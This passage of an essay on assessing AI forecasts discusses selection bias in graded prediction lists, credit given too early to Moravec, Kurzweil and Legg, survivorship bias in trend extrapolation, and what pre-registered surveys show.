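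The choice of predictions matters at least as much. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger grades what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90 percent of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and loud predictions are probably worse than average. But someone who read only this list would conclude that AI is overhyped, the opposite of what they would conclude from Todd's alone.

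People also give extrapolators credit too early. The AI Futures Project praises Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg for predictions that seem to be holding up. Moravec's first date for human-level AI, 2010, was wrong, and in 1999 he moved it to 2040. Kurzweil's date is 2029 and Legg's is 2028. Neither date has arrived, so they look accurate only because today's forecasters expect similar dates. Kokotajlo says his favourite example of a successful forecast, a 2021 story about what 2026 would look like, was based almost entirely on intuition.

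Readers of Astral Codex Ten had a version of this argument when one called the record of trend extrapolation shaky and Alexander answered with Moore's law, US economic growth and solar power. All three are good examples, but people remember them because they lasted, and rarely cite trends that faded after three years. Sceptics benefit in the same way, because few people keep track of the times someone wrongly announced that a trend was about to end.

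Surveys that fix their questions in advance avoid most of this. In the AI Digest survey, neither camp did better on benchmarks, and the median forecast for revenue was far too low. This is reasonable evidence for betting that a recent measured trend will continue for a year or so rather than slow down, but very little evidence about which camp will be right about AGI.
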